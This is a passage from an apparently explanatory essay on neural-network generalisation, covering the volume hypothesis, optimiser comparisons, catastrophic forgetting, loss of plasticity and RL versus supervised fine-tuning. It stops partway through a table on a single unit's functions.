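*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that guess and check reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's, and proposed the volume hypothesis to explain it. The experiments used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights drawn between −1 and 1. The network had to tell apart two classes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or from CIFAR-10, after training on 2 to 32 images. In slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang notes that the same network can fit the training images and misclassify 10,000 test images. So these successes meet Sutton's condition that the result could have gone either way.

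For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other gradient-free searches, including one that changes a single weight at a time. These also generalised about as well as SGD. According to the slides, this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because a step-by-step search need not sample evenly from the solutions that fit the training data.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and attributed the tie to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 LeNet networks that fit 16 images of zeros and sevens, then tested the networks on 2,008 other images.

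| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Uniform, −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard scale | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer of this kind of network by a positive number multiplies the outputs by that number but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Scale does affect SGD, because SGD follows the loss. Starting weights as large as 1 produce large outputs, and images classified correctly with a high score hardly affect the gradient. SGD then almost stops as soon as it fits the data, while the boundary is still close to the training images. Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, scales each layer's weights to its size, so the outputs start smaller and SGD keeps widening the margin. Chiang and colleagues had in effect compared random search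 with a version of SGD that stopped early.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from 500 networks found by guess and check. These networks already fitted all 16 training images and had an average test accuracy of 82.5%. SGD improved nearly all of them and raised the average to 95%. Since every network fitted the data before SGD began, SGD must have moved them from typical fitting solutions to ones that generalise better.

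On this task, the architecture was enough to raise accuracy from 50% to about 83%, and SGD with the right starting scale added another 13.5 points. This is direct evidence against the claim that gradient descent has no tendency towards good solutions. Sutton could reply that researchers had to work out the right starting scale, and that without it SGD was hardly better than guessing. But that scale helped only in combination with SGD; it did not improve random search.

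### Misleading comparisons of losses

The two groups also disagreed about which networks to compare. Chiang and colleagues compared random search with SGD only among networks whose training losses fell within the same narrow band. Chiang acknowledges in the slides that SGD would otherwise do "much much better", because most of the networks that guess and check finds have higher losses. But SGD may generalise better because it reaches a lower loss, with a wider margin. If so, comparing only networks with similar losses hides the advantage the experiment is meant to detect.

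Loss is also hard to compare between networks. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, doubling its weights lowers the loss without changing any answer. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided the output by the size of each layer, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Peleg and Hein objected that this treats wide networks differently from narrow ones. For example, a layer that passes on 4 signals unchanged has four weights of 1 and the rest are 0, so its size is 2. With 100 signals, its size is 10. Neither layer stretches its input, but the calculation shrinks the wider network's output five times as much.

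Whether random search improves with network width depends on how the loss is measured. Chiang and colleagues found that, among networks with similar loss, random search improved as networks became wider, and Peleg and Hein reproduced this with the same measure. Peleg and Hein then divided the network's output instead by the steepest rate at which it changes with the input, estimated at the training and test images. This better indicates how far an image lies from the decision boundary. Among networks with similar values of this new loss, random search became worse with width.

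Because of this ambiguity, Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on plain average test accuracy, which needs no such correction. By that measure, increasing width made almost no difference to random search on most tasks but clearly improved SGD. It also hardly changed the chance that a random network fits the data. They found the same pattern in an MLP and a small residual network, so the benefit of width came from SGD. The narrowest LeNet could generalise well when trained on 400 images, so good weights existed at that width, but SGD's bias was not enough to find them from the small training sets.

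### Estimating volume without guessing

To test the volume hypothesis on more data, researchers have used methods from physics to estimate how much of the weight space has a given property. Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, did this for a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Most of the settings that fitted the training data, measured by volume, had very high test accuracy.

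Zhang then studied four larger tasks with Entao Yang and others in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). They treated the weights as particle positions and the training loss as energy. They then used molecular simulation to calculate the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space, for each combination of training loss and test performance. They bounded the weights because the volume could otherwise be infinite.

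Yang and colleagues found that the high-volume solutions generally did better than those SGD reached. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

These findings seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, since Peleg and Hein had stopped at 32 images and Yang and colleagues had used larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues estimated the volumes for 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. They restricted every weight to −1 or 1, so measuring volume meant counting weight settings. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, so it has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings.

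Let *g*(*A*, *Q*) be the number of settings that get *A* training images and *Q* test images right. Among settings with a perfect training score, the *Q* with the largest count is the test score that guess and check would almost certainly produce. The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates these counts with a random walk. It starts by treating all the counts as equal, and at each step it flips a few weights, usually between three and nine, and accepts the change with probability

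$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{g(A, Q)}{g(A', Q')}\right)$$

where *A*′ and *Q*′ are the scores after the change. It then multiplies the estimate for its current position by a factor *f*, which starts at about 2.718. Every visit to a combination of scores therefore makes a return less likely. An ordinary random walk would almost never reach a combination with a millionth as many settings as its neighbour. This one keeps raising the estimate for the common combination until it visits both about equally often, and by then the ratio of the two estimates is close to the true ratio of the counts. Whenever the visits are roughly even, the algorithm replaces *f* with its square root, so later corrections become finer.

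Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once on overlapping ranges of scores, and let neighbouring walks swap networks. The walks covered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a ten-point band around the peak. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours. The table gives the accuracy of random search and how many points gradient descent beat it by.

| Data and model | Random, 30 images | Random, 300 | Random, 600 | Gap, 30 images | Gap, 300 | Gap, 600 |
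|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5% | 66.6% | 75.0% | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5% | 70.5% | 72.9% | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9% | 68.7% | 77.1% | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7% | 62.1% | 67.3% | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4% | 61.5% | 65.6% | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% | 62.0% | 68.1% | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

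The gap shrank each time the number of training images increased, except for the deeper model on MNIST, where it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. That may be noise, because this model's gradient-descent scores varied by about five points between runs. When Pakman and colleagues used small batches instead of the whole training set at each training step, three of the six gaps rose slightly between 300 and 600 images, but all six remained far smaller than at 30.

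The gap shrinks partly because it is measured in percentage points, which leave less room for a difference as both scores approach 100%. For the base model on MNIST, random search made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent when both had 30 images, and 2.2 times as many when both had 600. From 30 to 600 images, this ratio rose for all three MNIST models and fell for all three Fashion-MNIST models, so by this measure more data reduced gradient descent's advantage only on Fashion-MNIST.

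The table also does not fully reconcile the earlier studies. Yang and colleagues found that high-volume solutions generally beat SGD, but here gradient descent did better in every row. The two studies also used different types of weight and estimation methods, so the amount of data may not be the only reason their results differ.

Peleg and Hein's lesson about badly tuned optimisers also applies here. Pakman and colleagues trained with BinaryConnect, a method for networks with two-valued weights, and the Adam optimiser at a single step size, so a better-tuned optimiser could have widened the gaps. They tested networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights on at most 600 training images, and they say they did not aim to model large-scale training directly. With 600 images, gradient descent was still 5.4 to 13.5 points ahead, so the table does not establish that the gap would close with more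 data.

Pakman and colleagues also found that test scores clustered more tightly around the peak as the training set grew. In a related result, Fan, Sandlund and Ko's *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) found solutions that generalise well but occupy so little volume that training is unlikely to find them, and showed that these solutions become relatively large as data are added. Like Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the paper measured the size of individual regions of low training loss. Guess and check tests whether most solutions that fit the training data generalise, and a large region around one solution does not establish that.

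### Wide and deep networks

Theorists can analyse guess and check mathematically without running it. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) did this for matrix factorisation, which fills in a matrix's missing entries by modelling it as a product of matrices. They proved that the accuracy of guess and check on the missing entries approaches chance level as the width of the factorisation grows, but approaches perfect as the number of layers grows.

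A two-by-two table with one missing entry shows why greater width makes random search generalise worse. With two layers and a width of one, every entry is the product of a row weight and a column weight. If the top row is 2 and 4 and the bottom row starts with 3, the last entry must be 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so any random draw that fits the known entries also gets the missing one right. With a width of 1,000, each entry is the sum of 1,000 such products. If the weights are independent and average zero, the entries behave almost like independent random numbers, and the three known ones give almost no information about the fourth. Gradient descent from small initial weights avoids this problem because it is biased towards low-rank solutions. Alexander and colleagues describe their result as the first canonical case in which guess and check is provably inferior.

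Depth has the opposite effect because multiplying many random matrices stretches some directions far more than others. If the second-strongest pattern in the product loses 30% relative to the strongest with each layer, it is less than a thousandth as strong after 20 layers. Nearly every random draw is then close to rank one. This bias leads to the correct completion if the true table has rank one, but it would not help with a table that needs several equally strong patterns.

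The experiments with image classifiers and other small networks do not follow the same pattern:

| Study | Model | Effect of width on random solutions | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Small image classifiers, up to 32 images | Little change | Worse |
| Pakman and colleagues | Two-valued weights, 30 to 600 images | Usually slightly better | Mixed |
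| Ge Zhang | Small network, spiral data | Not tested | Better |

In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD also stayed level or got worse with depth, so they attributed the decline to the architecture. Deep networks do well with enough data, and Peleg and Hein suspect that the same would hold for random search, so they do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Good solutions may take up most of an architecture's volume for one task and training set size but not for another, so the architecture's contribution depends on both.

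### Whether the hypothesis is circular

Even where most solutions that fit the data generalise, Pakman and colleagues doubt that this explains generalisation. They call volume as a basic explanation "either tautological or ill-defined". Measuring the volume of good solutions requires first deciding which solutions are good, and that depends on the new cases. On Shah and colleagues' stacked pictures, the same network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but no better than chance after the experimenters shuffled the digits, even though its weights and the volume around them had not changed. Saying that networks generalise because most solutions that fit the data generalise is therefore close to restating that they generalise.

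Pakman and colleagues propose starting instead from the functions that networks with random weights compute. If these networks compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, that bias is a property of the architecture and the distribution of the weights, and one can measure it without a test set. If the true pattern is also simple, it follows that good solutions fill a large volume of weight space.

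Volume also depends on how the weights are written. If a weight *w* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it has a one in four chance of being below 0.25. If the same weight is written as *u*², with *u* equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that chance rises to one in two, because *u* only has to be below 0.5. Both versions can make exactly the same predictions, but guess and check will favour small weights more in the second. A claim about volume therefore needs a stated architecture and weight distribution, as well as a separate condition on the data.

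*Deep lifts* contains a theorem with all of these. Madhow and Wang assume a ReLU network of width *W* and depth *D*, weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, and data that a smaller network of width *w* and depth *d* could explain. The condition on the data doesn't involve test performance, so the argument is not circular. They show that each small solution corresponds to an exponentially large volume of settings of the big network that do nearly the same thing, and that this volume is far larger than the volume of settings that fit the training data but generalise badly. The error of a random network that fits the training data then shrinks roughly as *wdWD*/*n*, where *n* is the number of training examples. They also show that such networks can still generalise when some labels are wrong. For a target of width 10 and depth 2 inside a network of width 100 and depth 5, *wdWD* is 10,000.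 Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the guarantee becomes informative only beyond about 10,000 examples, far more than anyone could fit by guessing.

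## Comparing learning algorithms on forgetting and transfer

In practice, the choice is between gradient-based algorithms, since nobody trains large networks by guessing. Experimenters can change the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), keep everything else fixed, and see whether the network generalises differently. The same method can test Sutton's evidence from interference, since some algorithms may damage old skills less than others.

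### How four optimisers scale their updates

SGD multiplies every gradient by the same step size. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. Shampoo and Muon treat a layer's weights as a matrix and rescale patterns of change that run across many weights. Shampoo bases the rescaling on statistics from past gradients. Muon averages the gradient over recent steps and then makes all the patterns in that average about equally strong.

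Suppose a layer has four weights and the first gradient is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix} = 4.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + 0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pattern in which all four weights change together is nine times as strong as the other. The table shows each optimiser's first update without the step size and minus sign.

| Optimiser | Top row | Bottom row | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
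|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Adam | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shampoo or Muon | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adam evens out the individual weights and in this case removes the weak pattern, while Shampoo and Muon even out the patterns. If the weak pattern comes from a rare kind of example, the choice of optimiser could affect whether the network learns it.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that optimisers like Shampoo should also reduce forgetting. SGD works out the change to each weight as if the others would stay fixed, so it tends to overshoot and then correct itself. Pascanu and colleagues believe this wasted movement spreads what the network has learned over more dimensions than necessary, leaving less room for later tasks.

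Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of the MNIST digits in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately and gave all three the same starting weights. Averaged over ten random seeds, the networks trained with Shampoo performed best across the three tasks at the end of training, and those with 100 hidden units had representations that occupied fewer dimensions. Because training on each task stopped at the best test score, they attribute Shampoo's advantage to less forgetting.

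In a second experiment, a network learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, it ended with high accuracy only on the last pair, and a lower step size did not help. With Shampoo, it still forgot earlier pairs, but less. Pascanu and colleagues describe these tests as closer to thought experiments than to a contribution to method. They did not test whether the smaller representation caused the reduced forgetting.

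Their paper makes it hard to credit either the optimiser or the architecture. Writing each weight as a power of another number makes small weights change slowly, as in the difference-of-squares model of Woodworth and colleagues. But an engineer can get the same effect without changing the model, by multiplying each gradient by a power of the weight's size. Both methods produce the same bias towards solutions with many near-zero weights, so whether that bias belongs to the algorithm or the architecture depends only on the engineer's choice of notation.

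### Different functions with the same error

An optimiser can change what a network learns without improving its score. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much the prices of S&P 500 shares would fluctuate the next day. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and tuned each of the twelve combinations. In 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations, the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

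To see whether the optimisers produced different forecasts, they retrained the networks with each optimiser, using the same starting weights and batches. In eleven of twelve comparisons, switching optimisers changed the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as rerunning either one. The forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Forecasts can differ and still be equally wrong if they miss in different directions, as 9 and 11 do when the true value is 10.

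Depending on the choice, portfolios built from the forecasts differed by up to 58% in how much trading they required, though their risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar. But the lowest error came from a linear model using averages over periods that economists had chosen by hand.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, found a case where one optimiser did seem to generalise better. Each example belonged to one of three types, which made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. The label was the product of two hidden signs, and the type determined which two. The inputs also included a misleading cue and many irrelevant numbers. Muon beat SGD with momentum by about one point overall, but by twelve on the rarest type. Zhang and Liu then froze the weights attached to the irrelevant numbers at their random starting values, and retuned each optimiser.

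| Accuracy on the rare type | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trainable | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Muon's advantage disappeared when Zhang and Liu froze the weights for irrelevant inputs, although the rule and its frequency had not changed. The advantage therefore depended on letting the networks adapt to those inputs. Freezing also helped every optimiser more than switching to Muon had helped SGD. This fits Sutton's view rather well, since Zhang and Liu knew which weights to freeze only because they had generated the data.

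The ranking reversed on a task where the label was the product of ten hidden signs. SGD with momentum scored 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%. With thirteen or more signs, all three were close to chance, even though an ideal predictor would have scored above 90%.

### Flat minima

A long-standing proposal is that some optimisers generalise better than others because they find flatter minima. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. The noise from SGD's small batches may keep it from settling in sharp minima. Some theorists expect flat minima to generalise well because their weights need less precision and so take fewer bits to describe. The idea led to SAM, an optimiser that updates the weights using the gradient from a nearby point where the loss is higher. Pascanu and colleagues cite SAM as an algorithm designed for generalisation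 rather than speed.

The dispute is partly about whether flatness means anything. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But the loss becomes 100 times as curved along the second layer's weights and a hundredth as curved along the first's. A measure of flatness that changes when the function doesn't cannot by itself explain how well the function performs on new data. Fan and colleagues' sharp solutions that generalise well are further evidence against a simple rule that flatter solutions generalise better.

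### A difference made by unequal tuning

Comparing optimisers at the same step size is unfair because they can move the weights by very different amounts. If a weight's gradient is steadily 0.01 and the step size is 0.001, SGD moves the weight by 0.00001 per step. Adam first divides the gradient by its typical size, so it moves the weight by about 0.001, a hundred times as far.

Das and colleagues compared how much the scale of the starting weights affected test accuracy under four optimisers. At a step size of 0.001, it moved accuracy by 26.5 points under SGD, but by only 4.3 under Adam, 4.7 under AdamW and 4.0 under Muon. When they raised SGD's step size to 0.01 and added a penalty on large weights, its spread fell to 0.3 points, so the first result doesn't show that the other three are inherently more robust. Das and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the whole training recipe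 rather than the optimiser alone.

Separate tuning is fairer, but experimenters must then choose what to tune for, and this choice matters a great deal when they measure forgetting.

### Why new training damages old skills

Learning a new example can interfere with an old one even when the network has the capacity to fit both. The two-weight model from earlier learned the weights (1, 2) from the input (1, 2) and the output 5. Suppose it now trains only on a new example with input (1, 1) and output 0. Its prediction for the new input is 3, and gradient descent moves the weights along (1, 1) until the prediction is 0, which happens at (−0.5, 0.5). The prediction for the old input falls from 5 to 0.5, even though the weights (−5, 5) would fit both examples.

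For any linear model, a step of training on the new example changes the old prediction by

$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) = \eta \; e_{\text{new}} \; (x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

where *e* is the error on the new example and the last factor measures how much the two inputs overlap. In a deep network, the same formula holds approximately for small steps, with the gradients of the two outputs in place of the inputs. If the overlap is zero, training on one example has no effect on the other. If it is positive, both predictions move in the same direction, which helps when both need to and does damage when they don't. Useful transfer and interference therefore come from the same mechanism, as Sutton's broad definition of generalisation implies, and an algorithm that removed every overlap would prevent both.

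If both examples had been in the training set together, gradient descent would have found (−5, 5). Engineers rely on this when they mix old data with new, or discard the old network and train a new one on all the data. Retraining a large language model can cost millions of dollars each time, and retraining is a poor fit for Sutton's ideal agent because that agent learns from one continuous stream of experience.

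### Loss of plasticity

A network trained for a long time can also lose its ability to learn anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a sequence of tasks made from ImageNet. In each task, the network had to tell apart a different pair of classes, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, and the network was tested only on the current one, so a falling score meant that it was learning less well. Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model or worse, whatever the step size.

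In another test, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Even when the floor's friction stayed constant, the robot's performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant. A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every input also has a zero gradient, so gradient descent cannot reactivate it.

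Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random weights at each step. It maintained learning on the ImageNet tasks and did better overall than the other methods on the robot. They conclude in their abstract that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. But in the ImageNet tests, an ordinary penalty on large weights kept performance improving over at least 5,000 tasks without added randomness. On the robot, the penalty reduced the collapse but made the weights too small for the agent to commit to good behaviour. So the need for randomness depends on the problem. The popular methods Adam and dropout made the loss of plasticity worse.

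Those networks were small by current standards. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. The models trained on 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of eight languages in turn, then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and measured how quickly the copy learned Vietnamese, which was not among the eight.

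All the models eventually got worse at learning Vietnamese, but larger ones did so later. The decline began right after the first cycle for the models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, and only after the seventh for the one with 83 million. By then, that model had trained on 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 per parameter. The largest model first became more than 1.5% better at learning Vietnamese, so training on other languages helped it for a long time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that the delay before the decline grows less than proportionally with model size, and that a decline also occurs when the languages are mixed throughout training. This supports Sutton's concern about agents that never stop learning, but is less relevant to models that train once and then stop.

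### Learning the step sizes

Sutton's proposed cure for forgetting begins with a separate step size for every weight. In Sequoia Capital's interview, he said that most weights should have tiny step sizes, so that a new example changes only the right places. He published a method for learning them in 1992, under the title *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*. For a linear model with inputs *x*ᵢ and prediction error *δ*, the updates are

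$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta \, \delta \, x_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i = e^{\beta_i}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i \, \delta \, x_i$$

Here *α*ᵢ is the step size for weight *i*, *θ* controls how fast the step sizes change, and *h*ᵢ is a fading record of recent changes to the weight. If the latest change has the same sign as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If the signs differ, the weight has been overshooting and its step size shrinks.

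Sutton tested the method on a problem with 20 inputs, only five of which affected the output. Every 20 examples, one of those five effects changed sign, so the model had to keep learning. The best single step size gave an average squared error of about 3.5, and the learned step sizes reduced it to about 1.5. A single step size has to be large enough to follow the changing effects, but then the other 15 weights also keep moving, which adds noise. The adaptive method learned to keep those 15 nearly still. It applies gradient descent a second time, to the step sizes, and so does what Sutton says ordinary gradient descent doesn't do.

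But separate step sizes cannot always prevent interference. In the two-weight example, if only the first weight can change, training on the new example ends at (−2, 2), and the old prediction falls from 5 to 2 rather than to 0.5. No other choice of positive step sizes does better, because changing either weight moves both predictions in the same direction. To learn the new example without harming the old prediction, the model would need another feature that distinguishes the two examples. Sutton's solution could supply one through its second part, which is to keep generating new units, as continual backpropagation does.

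Javed, his co-founder, said that engineers could not start updating an existing model with these algorithms. They would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes along with everything else. Sutton hoped to combine the two parts within the next couple of years.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Language models offer a larger test of interference, because companies routinely train them further after their initial training, which is called fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both use gradients. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate supplied answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

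*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on a 3-billion-parameter language model that learned mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and on a robot model that learned to pick up a can. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between the new skill and older ones. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of older ones. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but consistently caused more forgetting, especially when the new task was mathematics.

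Their explanation concerns which of several correct solutions training reaches. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.5, answer B with 0.3 and answer C with 0.2, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning can drop C and keep A and B in proportion, at 0.625 and 0.375. Supervised fine-tuning on a dataset that always answers B pushes the model to give B every time. Both models are then always right. The usual measure of how far a new distribution *q* is from an old one *p* is the KL divergence,

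$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

which is 0.22 for the first model and 1.20 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model. So the algorithm itself favours the less disruptive solutions, which is the kind of preference that Sutton says is missing.

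To test whether divergence predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to say whether a digit was odd or even and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothing. Divergence on the new task, measured from the old model to the new one, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it accounted for 71%. When they then trained the small network by supervised learning on correct answers chosen to minimise divergence, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network that had been through reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. So the benefit came from the answers the network trained on, and reinforcement learning is one automatic way to produce suitable ones.

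Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, independently found the same advantage in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, and also traced it to training on the model's own current outputs. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using answers generated only once, by the original model, was not enough.

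*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that supervised training on new data alone removes old answers entirely in a simplified model where old and new answers don't overlap, even though the model could represent both. The model divides its probability between the two kinds of answer. If the old kind has share *β*, the loss is −log(1 − *β*), which is smallest when *β* is zero.

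### Challenges to the account

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, report weak evidence against the divergence explanation. Their model kept more of its earlier skills after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, even though it diverged more. The evidence is weak because they measured divergence on the old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues' rule concerns the new one. They also tested only one model and began reinforcement learning from the supervised version.

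Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) pose a stronger challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that supervised fine-tuning appears to cause so much forgetting because experimenters choose its settings for the best score on the new task. On a tool-use task, a smaller step size and batch size lowered the score on the new skill by 1.03 points but kept the score on earlier skills 9.27 points higher. In the case where Chen and colleagues had found the worst forgetting, supervised fine-tuning with different settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss of earlier skills. Chen and colleagues had reported that a smaller step size reduced forgetting but could not reach the same score on the new task.

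Most of Joshi and colleagues' comparisons use self-distillation instead of reinforcement learning. In self-distillation, a copy of the model is given a correct answer and guides the original model as it generates its own. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model, with both methods tuned for combined performance on new and old skills.

| New task | Method | Gain on new task (points) | Loss on earlier skills (points) |
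|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Chemistry | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | Supervised | 28.5 | 2.7 |
| Tool use | Self-distillation | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods are about equal on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation is clearly better on the bar exam. With losses on earlier skills limited to 3 points, self-distillation gains 18.5 points on the exam, while supervised fine-tuning gains only 7.3. Self-distillation also works with a wider range of step sizes. Training on a model's own outputs therefore still has an advantage, but it is smaller and less general than the earlier comparisons suggested. Joshi and colleagues did not repeat the experiments in *RL's Razor*, which had already compared the methods over dozens of settings.

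Their result could support either side of the argument about Sutton. Ordinary gradient descent on supplied answers can preserve old skills, so catastrophic interference is not inevitable. But whether it does depends on settings that someone has to choose with old skills in mind. A program can automate much of that choice. Joshi and colleagues' search procedure tried four settings instead of 21 and found the best one on two of the three tasks, but people still have to supply tests of the skills they want to keep.

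### Methods designed for transfer

When Sutton told Patel that modern deep learning uses no automated techniques to promote transfer, he meant transfer between the states an agent encounters, not between separate games or tasks. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs is widely used and reduces harmful interference, although nobody designed it for that purpose. The claim is more plausible if it covers only methods designed specifically to perform well under new conditions.

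Meta-learning is one such attempt. In a well-known version from 2017, called MAML, a program trains on many small tasks and looks for starting weights from which one step of gradient descent works well on each:

$$\min_w \sum_i L_i^{\text{new}}\big(w - \eta \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(w)\big)$$

The outer loss uses examples that the inner step did not train on, so error on new data is part of what the algorithm minimises. Ordinary gradient descent has no such term. The method's weakness is that someone has to supply the tasks, and the learned starting point may not help with a different kind of task. Sutton's 1992 method applies a similar idea to step sizes and needs only a single stream of data. Javed said that many researchers explored meta-learning for a fixed distribution of problems between 2016 and 2018, while he and Sutton want it to work from one stream of experience.

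Invariant risk minimisation, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses differences between training sources to detect shortcuts. Their test case was a set of coloured digits in two groups, low and high. The digit's shape gave the right label 75% of the time in every source. Its colour gave the right label 80% of the time in one training source and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test. A network that relies on colour should be 80% confident in the first source and 90% in the second, so no single level of confidence is best for both. With shape, 75% is best everywhere. The method therefore adds a penalty whenever rescaling the network's output *f* would lower the loss in any one source *e*:

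$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} L_e(s f) \Big|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Plain training scored about 17% on the test digits, far worse than guessing, while the new method scored about 67%. The algorithm found the stable feature by itself, but only after people had divided the data into sources where the shortcut's reliability differed.

The advantage did not carry over to a broader comparison. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared fourteen algorithms on seven collections of images from several sources, such as photographs and sketches of the same objects. Every method used the same kind of network and received the same tuning effort. On average, no method beat plain training on the pooled data by more than one percentage point. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers apparently came from weak baselines and unequal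 tuning. This result is consistent with Sutton's view that the field lacks reliable methods for promoting transfer, but it also means that plain gradient descent did about as well as the methods designed to replace it.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that such an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. In the coloured digits, the colour rule is right about 85% of the time on held-out examples from the two training sources, and the shape rule 75%, so choosing settings by accuracy on those examples would favour the colour rule. Choosing the rule that works better on the test requires some information about how the test will differ, which the pooled training score does not provide.

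## Changing the architecture

Comparing optimisers does not show how much of the preference for good solutions existed before training. The architecture determines which function each setting of the weights computes, and some functions come from far more settings than others. Researchers call this correspondence between weights and functions the parameter-function map. They measure it by drawing random weights and recording which function each draw produces, without training the network.

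### One unit, fourteen functions

Take a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs, *a* and *b*, coded as 1 and 0. It answers "yes" if *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* is above zero, and "no" otherwise. If all three numbers are drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, the functions have these shares of the weight space:

| Function | Share of weight settings |
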